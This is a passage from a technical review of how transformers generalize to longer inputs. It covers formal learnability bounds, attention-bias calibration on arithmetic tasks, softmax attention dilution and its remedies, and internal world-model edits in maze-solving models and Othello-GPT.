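Xu and colleagues label their theorems informal and assume unlimited training, but more training wouldn't close the main gap. The universal approximation theorem shows that a suitable transformer exists for a bounded set of inputs. It doesn't show that training finds that transformer, and it doesn't limit what the model does on other inputs. The claim that the model gives probability only to 0 and 1 at place n + 1 holds for inputs with zeros in that place. As with the original adder, the training data don't determine what the model does with a nonzero digit there. The extra assumption that it ignores the digit held almost perfectly for ordinary addition and less well for multiplication and for moduli 50 and 200.

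Models that edit strings show a related failure. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers to copy a string of a's and b's, to swap the two letters (flip), or to reverse the string. Error rates for models trained on strings of 31 to 40 letters quickly approached 100% on longer strings. But for copy and flip, the models mostly produced a correct beginning and then stopped too early.

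The researchers tested whether the end-of-sequence token caused the failure. In a second version of the tasks, they padded every target to 70 tokens with filler letters, so the result no longer ended where the sequence did. The models still switched to filler too early. Zavoral and colleagues hypothesize that transformers learn the algorithm and the structure of the training sequences together, and often follow the structure when the two conflict.

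They also suggest that the model may be able to continue and that blocking the stop and filler tokens could reveal this, but they did not test it. A correct beginning is weak evidence of this ability, since the first 40 letters of a copy depend only on the first 40 letters of the input. Reversal starts with the last letter, which is at an unfamiliar position in a longer string, and even the beginning of the reversed output was wrong. Their reversal model also had only one layer, which may be too few for the task.

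### Formal results on longer inputs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on a broad class of tasks. For each length n, the learner picks a transformer that matches the target on every input up to length n/2 and keeps a measure of complexity close to its minimum. If one fixed algorithm of a certain kind solves the task at all lengths, then for every large enough n the chosen transformer is also correct up to length n. The algorithm can use positions only locally, such as "the previous token", or periodically, such as "every second token".

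Tasks that qualify include those that can be solved by a program in C-RASP, a small language for counting earlier tokens and comparing the counts. Majority qualifies because a program can count each of the two symbols and compare the totals. Across eight algorithmic problems and 17 formal languages, the theory predicted well which tasks ordinarily trained transformers would generalize on from length 50 to lengths of 101 to 150.

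Huang and colleagues also prove that addition of n-digit numbers falls outside the class. For algorithms in the class, the information that must pass from the first half of the input to the second grows only logarithmically with the input's length, but adding two numbers requires all n digits of the first. The theorem covers only transformers with absolute positions or none, so it doesn't contradict the 100-digit additions of McLeish and colleagues. It shows that addition lacks the guarantee, not that it must fail in every experiment.

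The guarantee doesn't specify how long the training inputs have to be. For example, there is a C-RASP program for brackets nested at most four deep, yet none of Altabaa and colleagues' models generalized from length 32 to 256 on a similar task. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives the first bounds on the required length, for restricted models with one or two layers. It proves that these models generalize when shorter training inputs can reproduce the model's internal behaviour on a long one.

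No such bound exists for C-RASP in general. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from a program's size, even for programs of depth two. They also show that a training length exponential in the transformer's size is enough for transformers that calculate with a fixed number of bits, and that some tasks need this length.

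*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee for these fixed-precision transformers. If two of them agree on every input up to a threshold length C, they agree on all inputs. This holds because, without position encodings, such a model can pass through only a limited chain of internal states and never return to an earlier one, so any disagreement must already appear on some short input. A random sample is also enough for a low error rate on longer inputs if it is large and its strings are sufficiently longer than C. In experiments with ordinary training, longer training strings could greatly reduce the number needed.

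The theory assumes an idealized learner and a target that is itself a fixed-precision transformer, and it gives no guarantee below C. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are too large to give realistic lengths for actual models. Fixed-precision transformers are also less expressive than C-RASP programs and can't compute majority, so the result doesn't cover addition either. The claim that relative or abacus positions let a model add longer numbers still rests on experiments and the informal argument.

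## Extending learned attention patterns to longer inputs

A relative encoding can help a model apply one rule at every digit place, but researchers have to choose it before training. Duan, Shi and Xu (2023), in *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, started from trained models that had failed on longer numbers. Their method, Attention Bias Calibration (ABC), extends such a model's attention pattern to longer inputs, then trains again with the extended pattern in place. This raised accuracy on 10-digit addition from 0% to 100%. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from structure the first model learned, because the researchers supplied part of the pattern themselves.

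### Where the attention breaks down

The experiments used four tasks: adding 1 to a number (successor), adding two numbers, multiplying a number by a single digit (N×1), and determining whether a binary string contains an odd number of 1s (parity). Most training numbers had six digits. Each model has an encoder, which reads the whole problem, and a decoder, which writes the answer starting with the units digit. The decoder attends to the digits it has already written and, through cross-attention, to the digits of the problem.

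In the successor task, each digit of the answer depends on the input digit with the same place value and on a possible carry from the next lower place. Because only the answer is written in reverse, starting with the units, the correct cross-attention weights lie on an anti-diagonal, from the top right corner of the attention table to the bottom left.

Duan and colleagues plotted these weights for a 20-digit number. The weights followed the anti-diagonal only up to the sixth digit from the right, and the answer was correct only up to that digit. One head followed the digits of the first number and another followed those of the second, again only up to the training length.

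### From a small attention table to a larger one

ABC treats each head separately. Suppose the table for training inputs has m rows (answer positions) and n columns (input positions), and the table for longer inputs has M rows and N columns.

1. Run the trained model on a random sample of K training inputs. For each input x, record the score S(i, j; x) = q(i) · k(j) between answer position i and input position j.
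2. Average over the examples: Ā(i, j) = (1/K) Σ S(i, j; x).
3. Average along every line l in three directions, which are diagonals, anti-diagonals and columns: d(l) = (1/|l|) Σ Ā(i, j), where the sum runs over the |l| cells on the line.
4. Subtract the largest line average in that direction, so that the strongest line gets 0 and the others get negative values.
5. Replace weak lines with −∞. One version of the paper sets the cut-off at μ + 4σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the line averages.
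6. Extend the surviving lines across the M × N table and put −∞ in every other cell.
7. Merge the three directions by keeping the largest value in each cell. If no line survived, put 0 everywhere, which leaves the head free to attend as it likes.

The second round of training adds the resulting bias B to the head's scores:

A(i, j) = softmax( q(i) · k(j) / √d + B(i, j) ).

Here is the procedure for an invented head in a model that adds 1 to three-digit numbers. The average scores are:

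| Answer digit | Input hundreds | Input tens | Input units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Tens | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The five anti-diagonals, from the top left corner to the bottom right, average 1, 1, 8, 1 and 1, with a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 2.8. With only five lines, no average can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, so a table this small needs a cut-off below four standard deviations. At 1.5 standard deviations, the cut-off is 2.4 + 1.5 × 2.8 = 6.6, and only the line with average 8 passes. The diagonals average 7, 2, 3.3, 0 and 9, so their cut-off is 9.2 and none passes. The three columns all average 3.3, so none stands out.

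Subtracting the maximum turns the 8 into 0. The bias for five-digit numbers is then:

| Answer digit | Input ten-thousands | Input thousands | Input hundreds | Input tens | Input units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | 0 |
| Tens | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |
| Hundreds | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Thousands | −∞ | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Ten-thousands | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |

A bias of −∞ sets a cell's weight to exactly zero. Only one cell is left in each row, so its weight is 1 whatever the scores are.

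The result in this example depends on how the two tables are aligned and where the cut-off is set. For anti-diagonals, the algorithm lines up the top right corners of the tables. If it had lined up the top left corners, the units digit of the answer would have drawn on the hundreds digit of the input. If the cut-off had been one standard deviation, the 9 in the corner would have counted as a strong diagonal of one cell, and extending it would have opened two cells that point to wrong digits.

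### Results and the limit at parity

On successor, addition and N×1, the plain models solved 100% of 6-digit problems and 0% of 10-digit problems. With ABC, accuracy on 50-digit numbers was 100% on successor and N×1 and 99.8% on addition. The second round of training took 1/100 to 1/10 as long as the first.

The biases also direct different heads to different parts of the input, although nobody specified this division by hand. For addition, three of the eight heads got a bias towards the first number and the other five towards the second. For N×1 multiplication, one head got a vertical line at the single-digit factor, which every answer digit needs.

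ABC could not help with parity because the plain model never learned the task, even within the training range, and so had no correct attention pattern for ABC to extend. Duan and colleagues had the model write the running parity after each bit, so that each step needed only the previous result and one new bit, but accuracy was still only 29% at the training length.

### What the second model inherits

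Duan and colleagues describe the second round of training both as fine-tuning the model and as training another one, so it is unclear whether the old weights carry over. If they do, the retraining time may be short partly because of what those weights already encode about adding digits. Otherwise, the time saved must come from the bias. The old weights alone can't explain the accuracy on long numbers, since the model scored 0% at 10 digits before the researchers added the bias.

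The pattern that carries over contains little information. A table with 8 rows and 16 columns, for example, has 23 diagonals, 23 anti-diagonals and 16 columns. The trained model determines which one or few of these 62 lines each head uses, and their relative strengths. The designers assumed that useful patterns follow such lines, that the lines continue beyond the training range, and that the tables should line up at a particular corner. For plain diagonals, the result is close to a relative encoding, since the bias depends only on the distance between two positions.

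The researchers had also written attention biases by hand, without using a trained model's pattern. For attention to earlier answer digits, the hand-written bias is

B(i, j) = 0 if 0 ≤ i − j ≤ w, and −∞ otherwise.

With w = 1, each position can attend only to itself and the one before it. In cross-attention, a similar window moves along the anti-diagonal. For addition, the researchers also interleaved the digits of the two numbers, so that 349 + 705 became +374095 and matching digits were adjacent. In some models, they replaced each position number i with i mod 3, so that the numbering repeats and longer inputs introduce no values that were not seen in training.

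| Task | Plain model, 10 digits | ABC, 50 digits | Window, 60 digits | Window and cyclic positions, 60 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 100% |
| N×1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Parity | 0.3% | Not applicable | 100% | 100% |

So the designers' knowledge was enough to solve all four tasks, including the one ABC can't handle. A later version of the paper, *Attention Bias as an Inductive Bias*, fits this reading because it attributes the plain model's failure to inadequate inductive bias (built-in assumptions that favour some rules over others).

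The addition results do show some benefit from using the learned pattern. ABC worked on sums in their ordinary format, while the hand-written window needed interleaved digits and even then failed at 10 digits with ordinary position numbers. This is probably because the window lets the same head attend to digits of both numbers, so the head needs positions to tell them apart. The learned biases avoid this by assigning the two numbers to different heads. A designer could have done the same by hand, but here the assignment came from the trained model.

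A better test would train new models from identical random weights, with the same data and number of steps, and vary only the bias. One group would get the bias from the trained adder, and others would get lines picked at random from the same three directions or a bias that ABC extracted from an untrained model. If the first group did better on long numbers, the learned pattern would have helped. To show that it adds something beyond the designers' knowledge, the learned bias would also have to match or beat a hand-written one on a task where the designers fixed the directions and the cut-off before anyone had worked out the pattern.

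### Copying attention between image models

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, included the untrained control in experiments on image models. Vision transformers treat patches of an image as tokens. The researchers took a teacher model that had learned to reconstruct hidden patches, and gave a randomly initialized student the teacher's attention weights for each image. The student had to learn everything else itself. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, accuracy was:

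- 83.0% for a model trained from scratch
- 85.1% for a student with copied attention
- 85.7% for a model that started from all the teacher's weights
- 72.7% for a student with attention copied from an untrained teacher.

The gain therefore depends on what the teacher learned. In a second version, the student learned to imitate the teacher's attention and reached the full 85.7%. On four sets of out-of-distribution images, this student did worse than the model that reused all the weights, but it kept about 64% to 91% of that model's advantage over training from scratch. So imitating the teacher's attention gave most of the benefit on these images, and the rest seems to need the teacher's other features.

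Li and colleagues also cite earlier language research that is closer to length generalization. Pre-training helped the language model BERT handle longer inputs on a few synthetic tasks, and hard-coding the attention patterns of a few specific heads gave the same benefit.

For images, however, the result depends on the teacher. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 model families. Students taught by seven of the families did better than students trained from scratch, while those taught by the other four did worse, by up to 5.1 percentage points. The four failing families have architectural components that the standard student lacks. Adding those components to the student with random weights turned all four failures into gains, although the same components made training from scratch worse. An attention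 pattern may therefore be useful only to a model that can process the result as the teacher did.

### Correct attention with wrong answers

Duan and colleagues conclude that, on their tasks, a transformer performs well as long as it attends to the right tokens. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes an adder for which this was not enough. The two-layer model produces all answer digits at once and was trained on three-digit sums in a format with room for six digits. After 500 passes over the training data, its heads attended to the correct digits at all six places, but it got only about 20% of six-digit sums right. Its internal vectors separated sums with a carry from sums without one less cleanly at the three unfamiliar places than at the familiar ones.

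As training on three-digit sums continued, attention at the unfamiliar digit places deteriorated. By 1,000 passes, accuracy on six-digit sums had fallen to 2%. Nothing in the training data depended on that part of the pattern.

The model from the 500th pass needed little more training. After 50 passes over just 500 six-digit sums, it solved 94% of six-digit sums and 97% of three-digit sums. The overall size of its weights changed by only 0.2%, which the study takes as a sign that the model kept its existing structure. This is weak evidence, because many individual weights can change while their overall size stays the same. But the model's internal patterns after this training were also clearer versions of the earlier ones.

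This is better evidence of reuse than ABC provides, since nobody told the model which digits to attend to, but it still lacks a matched control. Another model, trained from scratch on about 150,000 three-digit sums and only 100 six-digit ones, reached 93% on six-digit sums after 1,000 passes. So a model can learn from a few long examples without already knowing how to add, and starting with one that can add may mostly just shorten training. A useful test would be to repeat the fine-tuning from the 1,000th pass, when the model still adds three-digit numbers but has lost much of the longer attention pattern. If it then needed many more six-digit examples, losing that pattern would be a plausible cause.

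The benefit may also depend on the architecture. In a decoder, 500 six-digit examples mixed into training raised six-digit accuracy to only 59% and lowered three-digit accuracy.

### Attention that blurs as inputs grow

A head can also have the right pattern and lose it gradually, because softmax gives every token some weight. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this must eventually happen in ordinary transformers. Suppose a head attends to n tokens, all its scores lie between m and M, and a temperature θ divides the scores before the softmax. The largest possible numerator is exp(M/θ), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m/θ). With δ = M − m, no token can have a weight above

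(1/n) exp(δ/θ).

If δ and θ are fixed, this limit approaches zero as n grows. The scores stay within fixed bounds when the vocabulary is finite, because each layer is continuous and attention only averages vectors.

The input length at which blurring matters depends on δ. If one relevant token scores δ above all the others and θ is 1, its weight is e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1). Veličković and colleagues measured an average δ of 5.69 across heads in Gemma 2B, an open language model from Google, on about 4,000 tokens of code. At that value, the relevant token would get 95% of the weight among 16 tokens, 22% among 1,024 and less than 2% among 16,384. The largest value they measured, 14.78, would keep the weight above 99% even among 16,384 tokens. The theorem guarantees blurring at some length, but for some heads that length may be far beyond any input they receive.

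The researchers then trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and report one of that item's features. On larger sets, they tried lowering the temperature when the head's attention weights were too spread out, using a formula fitted to examples where the correct item did not have the highest score. This does not change the model's learned parameters.

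| Items in the set | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy with adjusted temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

At 1,024 items, sharpening recovered 3.9 of the 44.8 points the model had lost, or about 9%. Sharpening can only strengthen the head's existing ranking, and on large sets the wrong item may have the highest score. For this reason, the researchers expected a temperature of zero, which gives all the weight to the top item, to reduce accuracy. Larger sets from the same distribution also have more values close to the maximum, so the head has to make finer distinctions than in training. Blurring therefore probably explains only part of this failure.

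Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 2B model to carry out 30 algorithms in text, but applying the same formula only at test time did not work well. Numbers in those tasks often span several tokens, so a head that focuses on one token misses part of the number. When the researchers fine-tuned the model with the adjusted softmax in place, it improved on nearly all 30 algorithms. They call their method ad hoc and recommend more work on architectures that don't rely entirely on softmax.

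Blurring also helps explain why parity is hard. Duan and colleagues cite a proof that changing one input symbol can change a softmax model's final activations by only about 1/n, but flipping any bit reverses the parity. The window avoids this limit because it keeps the number of visible tokens fixed as the input grows. ABC's −∞ entries have the same effect, so its success may come partly from removing competing tokens as well as from directing heads to the right ones.

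### Remedies that change the training

Other researchers have replaced the fixed temperature with one that depends on length. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies the scores by s log n, where s is a learned number. A token that scores δ above the rest then has the weight

n^(sδ) / (n^(sδ) + n − 1),

which approaches 1 as n grows if sδ is greater than 1. Models that trained with this change from the start generalized best to longer inputs, while adding it to finished models brought only some of the improvement. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for data in tables, cites a 2025 theoretical result that scaling by log n is necessary to keep attention sharp.

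A single scaling factor may not suit every head, since some need to focus on one token and others to average over many. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues for scaling heads separately for this reason. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) let each head of a 120-million-parameter language model learn its own scaling. The learned patterns clearly differed between heads, and a simple logarithm fitted many of them poorly.

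Vasylenko and colleagues also replaced softmax with a function called α-entmax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero:

weight(i) = max(0, (α − 1)z(i) − τ)^(1/(α − 1)).

Here z(i) is the score of token i, α is greater than 1, and the threshold τ makes the weights add up to one. If α = 2 and one token scores 2 while a thousand others score 1, the threshold is 1, so the first token gets all the weight. Adding more tokens with scores of 1 or less does not change this. Softmax would give the first token only about 0.3%. But a new token that scores above the threshold still takes some weight, and a head that needs to average many tokens may ignore too many of them. The method therefore adds a learned scaling that depends on the length and content of the input.

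Their model was trained on sequences of 64 tokens to recall items stored with given keys, and was still 95.3% accurate at about 65,000 tokens. It also used a mixture of position encodings that improved every method compared. Because the model used sparse attention from the start of training, the result doesn't show that a model already trained with softmax attention could gain as much from switching to sparse attention.

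*Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) keeps the softmax and normalizes each attention block's output, which reduced the effect of blurring on several algorithmic tasks. This suggests that a diluted signal can still be useful if a later step restores its size.

Some theory supports concentrating on attention. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) analyses a model that follows a chain of reasoning steps, and notes that its feed-forward part performs the same computation on whatever attention passes to it, regardless of input length. Performance on longer problems then depends on whether attention keeps selecting the right two clauses, and the feed-forward part of such a model could be reused unchanged. The six-digit adder fits this account less well, since its internal vectors were less orderly at unfamiliar places even where its attention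 was correct.

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) finds that attention also blurs in much larger models. It measures the entropy of attention, which is low when a few tokens get most of the weight. In a model with ordinary full attention, mean entropy rose from 4.44 to 7.07 nats as inputs grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. This is equivalent to spreading the weight evenly over about 85 tokens at the shorter length and 1,180 at the longer one. Based on tests of sharpening attention at inference time, the paper calls this dilution an important bottleneck for full attention. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) concludes that dilution also causes failures to find documents in inputs of around a million tokens. Besides rescaling the attention scores, it tries selecting a shortlist of documents first, so that attention is spread over fewer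 tokens.

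## Editing the internal map of mazes and game boards

Attention Bias Calibration changes which parts of longer inputs a model attends to. Other researchers have edited a model's internal vectors to change what it represents. If the model acts correctly on an edited vector that no training input could have produced, the layers after the edit can do more than the model's answers to ordinary inputs suggest. Mazes and board games suit this test because researchers know that a correct internal map would contain the maze's open passages or the contents of each square on the board.

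### A whole maze in one vector

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained decoders to find paths through grid mazes. The input lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, then the start, the target and a token that marks the beginning of the path. The model then writes the path one cell at a time. The best model, with about 9.6 million parameters, wrote exactly the right path for 82.4% of new 6 × 6 mazes.

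The researchers trained a linear probe for every possible wall. Each probe has a learned direction p and predicts a wall when x · p > 0.5, where x is the vector at the path-start token. After the second layer, the probes could reconstruct almost the entire maze from this one vector, with an average accuracy above 90%. Some of that accuracy is trivial because the outer walls are always present.

This doesn't show that the model uses the map to find its way. Some models solved mazes well without a map that linear probes could read, although the best models had one. The map became clearer during training at about the time accuracy rose most sharply, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues call "suggestive but incomplete" evidence of a causal role. The best model also did much worse on 7 × 7 mazes, getting only 29.3% of paths exactly right. It still reached the target 98.4% of the time, usually by breaking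 the rules, such as by passing through a wall.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) report in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* that efforts to steer these models along the probes' directions had little success, so editing did not settle whether the model uses the map. In their follow-up study, they looked for the map in a different way.

### Finding the connections

Spies and colleagues trained transformers on full 5 × 5 mazes and on 6 × 6 mazes with fewer connections. They placed both kinds inside a 7 × 7 grid so that every cell's token appeared during training. None of the mazes had loops, so each had exactly one solution. From a large sweep, they picked the best model for each of two position encodings. The model with learned absolute positions solved 96.6% of mazes, and the one with rotary positions (RoPE) solved 94.3%. Both have six layers and about 19 million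 parameters.

Each connection takes up four tokens in the input: a cell, a double arrow, another cell and a semicolon. In the first layer, some attention heads attend from each semicolon to the cell one or three tokens before it, so the semicolon's vector combines information about both connected cells. Three of the eight heads do this in the learned-position model, and all four do in the rotary model. In the learned-position model, the three heads also divide the grid like a chessboard, with one mainly covering cells of one colour and the other two mainly covering the other.

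To find out how the model stores the connections, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a small separate network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. It is useful because a network may store more features than its vectors have entries, so that individual entries mix several meanings. For a vector x, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W x + b) and x̂ = V f + c,

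where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f holds the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training makes x̂ close to x and adds a penalty for active features, so most entries of f are zero. The vectors here have 512 entries and the autoencoder had four times as many features, of which about 21 were active at a time for the rotary model and 28 for the learned-position model. Nobody tells the autoencoder what to look for, whereas a probe needs a label chosen in advance.

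The researchers then trained decision trees to predict from f whether a semicolon closed a particular connection. In the rotary model, a single feature was nearly always enough. In the learned-position model, each connection needed two features, one specific to that connection and one that the connections share.

Spies and colleagues think this is why the probe edits failed on models with learned positions. A probe finds one direction that separates "connection" from "no connection", and moving a vector along that direction would also change the generic feature. The edits may also have failed because the 2023 probes read the maze at the path-start token. An edit there would leave the original connections intact at the semicolons, where later layers could still read them.

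Replacing the model's vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions did not change the model's behaviour, so the features seem to keep the information it needs. The features also matched what the first-layer heads write at the semicolons, although in the learned-position model the match was good only after the researchers subtracted 0.6 times the generic feature, a figure they had chosen to maximize the match. A test with fewer assumptions, in which they replaced each head's output with its average from mazes without the connection, identified the same heads.

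### Switching connections on and off

With a feature for each connection, Spies and colleagues could change the maze inside the model:

1. Run the first layer and convert the vector at every semicolon into features.
2. Set the chosen connection's feature to the highest value seen in a small sample (on) or to zero (off).
3. Convert the features back into vectors and run the remaining layers.
4. Check whether the path is now correct for the changed maze.

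They tried this on 200 mazes for each connection feature and counted only mazes the model had solved before the edit. Switching connections on generally worked better than switching them off.

The learned-position model failed when the input listed more connections than in training. But when the researchers left the input unchanged and switched on an extra connection inside the model, it took the correct new path in 35% of cases. This edit adds a connection without adding tokens, so it introduces no unfamiliar positions. Spies and colleagues conclude that the model's maze-solving generalizes at least partly once the connections are separated from the position encoding.

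First-layer attention patterns suggest why longer lists cause errors. In the learned-position model, the heads attend one and three places back until about position 100, then five and seven places back. A semicolon after that point would collect the two cells of the previous connection instead of its own. Position 100 is close to where the list for a full 5 × 5 maze ends, since such a maze has 24 connections of four tokens each. The later layers may therefore be able to handle a longer list if the first layer collects the right cells.

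The performance of much larger models can also depend on the format in which they receive a maze. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested general language models from 2025 on similar mazes. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80–86% of mazes between 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 when given a list of connections, but only 16–34% when given a grid of characters.

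### What the 35% shows

The edit worked only 35% of the time, but this is evidence that the later layers can sometimes plan a route through a maze with more connections than any maze in training. In a full 5 × 5 maze, any extra connection also creates a loop, which no training maze had. Each edit added only one connection, so the result doesn't show how the later layers would handle the 48 connections of a full 7 × 7 maze.

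It is also unclear how many of the successes come from the meaning of the feature. The edit writes the same connection at every semicolon, at close to full strength, which is a large disturbance. The 2023 models often walked through walls on the way to the target. A disturbed model might do the same, and its path would sometimes cross the very wall that the new connection removes. Three control edits would help:

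- Switch on a different connection at the same strength, and count how often the model still takes the path that was counted as a success.
- Add a random vector of the same length at every semicolon.
- Switch on a connection in a maze that has fewer connections, so that the total stays within the training range.

The last control would separate the difficulty of the edit from the difficulty of the larger maze. If the edit also worked about 35% of the time in smaller mazes, the extra connection would not hurt the model's performance, and the failures would come from the editing method. If it worked 90% of the time there, the failures in the larger maze would come from a limit in the later layers.

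For the learned-position model, every attempt to remove a connection failed because of how the test was designed. The researchers first had to include the connection in the input, which made the list of connections longer than the model could handle, so the model was already failing before the edit. A fairer test would start from a sparser maze, where the list with the extra connection still fits within the trained length.

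That doesn't explain why removal also worked less well in the rotary model. Spies and colleagues suggest that transformers may rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. But the two edits also differ in size. Switching a connection on changes every semicolon, while switching it off changes almost only the one where it was active. The removed connection's cells also remain in the input, so later layers might recover the connection from there.

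### Othello boards that no game reaches

Edits worked far more reliably in Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model reads a list of moves and predicts a legal next move, without ever seeing the board or the rules.

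The model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, after which its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues trained another model only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games with all four openings was 0.02%, so it had not simply memorized sequences. The test games differ little from the training games, though, because games with different openings can reach the same board.

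The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square. Linear probes had an error rate above 20%, but small two-layer networks reduced it to 1.7%. To edit a square, the researchers adjusted the model's vector in small steps until the probe's output changed to the other colour. They repeated this in every layer from the middle of the network onwards, because later layers otherwise used unedited information and partly restored the original board.

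Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler representation. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy. The researchers could flip a disc just by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the vector at each layer.

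Both studies scored the edits the same way. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the model's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The figures without editing compare the model's original predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

| Edit | Errors without editing | Errors with editing |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
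| Flip a disc, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row is most similar to the maze result. No sequence of legal moves leads to these 1,000 boards, so no ordinary game could make the model represent them. Yet the edits removed about 98% of the errors, slightly more than on reachable boards. The part of the model that computes legal moves from a board clearly works beyond the boards in its training data.

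The Othello edits are easier in one respect, because an unreachable board still has 64 squares with familiar contents and only the combination is new, while the extra maze connection makes the map larger than any in training. In the maze, the model also gets an ordinary input wrong, and editing its internal map sometimes produces the right answer. The Othello result doesn't identify a similar failure that reuse could repair, because no list of legal moves leads to an unreachable board, so the model can't be given one as ordinary input.

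### A map read by many local rules

Later evidence suggests that Othello-GPT has learned a large collection of narrow rules rather than the general rule for legal moves, despite the good results on unreachable boards. Nanda and colleagues had already found a sign of this. From about the middle of a game, the model often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the full board. This became more common towards the end, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves and a shortcut may be enough. Edits to the internal board still worked in these late positions, averaging 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use both the map and the shortcuts.

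In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for the rules systematically. For each feed-forward neuron, they trained a small decision tree to predict its activity from the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Under a typical rule, a neuron activates when a certain square is empty, the next square on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc and the one after that holds the player's own.

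To test the rules, the researchers switched off the neurons for one such pattern. They compared positions where this pattern made a move legal with positions where only a different pattern made the same move legal. Outside the central 4 × 4 squares, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.8% of the second. The effect is specific to the pattern, but the move kept much of its probability in most positions, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues also point to evidence for circuits that update disc ownership without following such rules.

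Local rules would explain why the model can handle impossible boards. A rule that checks three squares works whatever is on the other 61, and almost any board consists of familiar three-square patterns. But a rule that applies only to particular squares would not help with the new squares on a 10 × 10 board, which would need their own rules. The three-digit adder would have the same difficulty with longer numbers if it learned each digit place separately.

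### Testing the map on new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test a model on a new task rather than directly editing its internals. If a model has learned the state of a world, such as the Othello board, and is fine-tuned on a few examples of a task that depends on that state, its other predictions should depend on the state too.

For Othello, the researchers assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model on 100 move sequences labelled by the boards they lead to. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels and looked at the predictions on sequences outside the fine-tuning data. No model could guess the random label of an unseen board, so the test doesn't measure accuracy. It measures which sequences the model treats alike. With m(x) for the fine-tuned model's prediction on sequence x, the two scores are

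- respecting the state: the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same board
- distinguishing states: one minus the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when they lead to different boards.

The researchers rescale both scores so that 0 means an uninformative model and 1 means a perfect one. The test needs both scores because a model that always outputs 1 respects the state perfectly but does not distinguish between states.

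They pretrained five types of network, including a 12-layer transformer whose top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. As a control, they fine-tuned the same networks from random weights. They also tried three ordinary tasks that depend on the board. The results for the transformer were:

| Test | From random weights | Pretrained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting the state | 0.71 | 0.70 |
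| Distinguishing states | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Which half of the board has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether black has more discs on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

On the random labels, pretraining left one score no better and lowered the other. Vafa and colleagues found that the pretrained transformer distinguished boards with different legal moves better (0.63) than different boards with the same legal moves (0.46). They conclude that the models group boards by the information needed to predict the next move. The three-digit adder likewise merges inputs that its training did not require it to distinguish.

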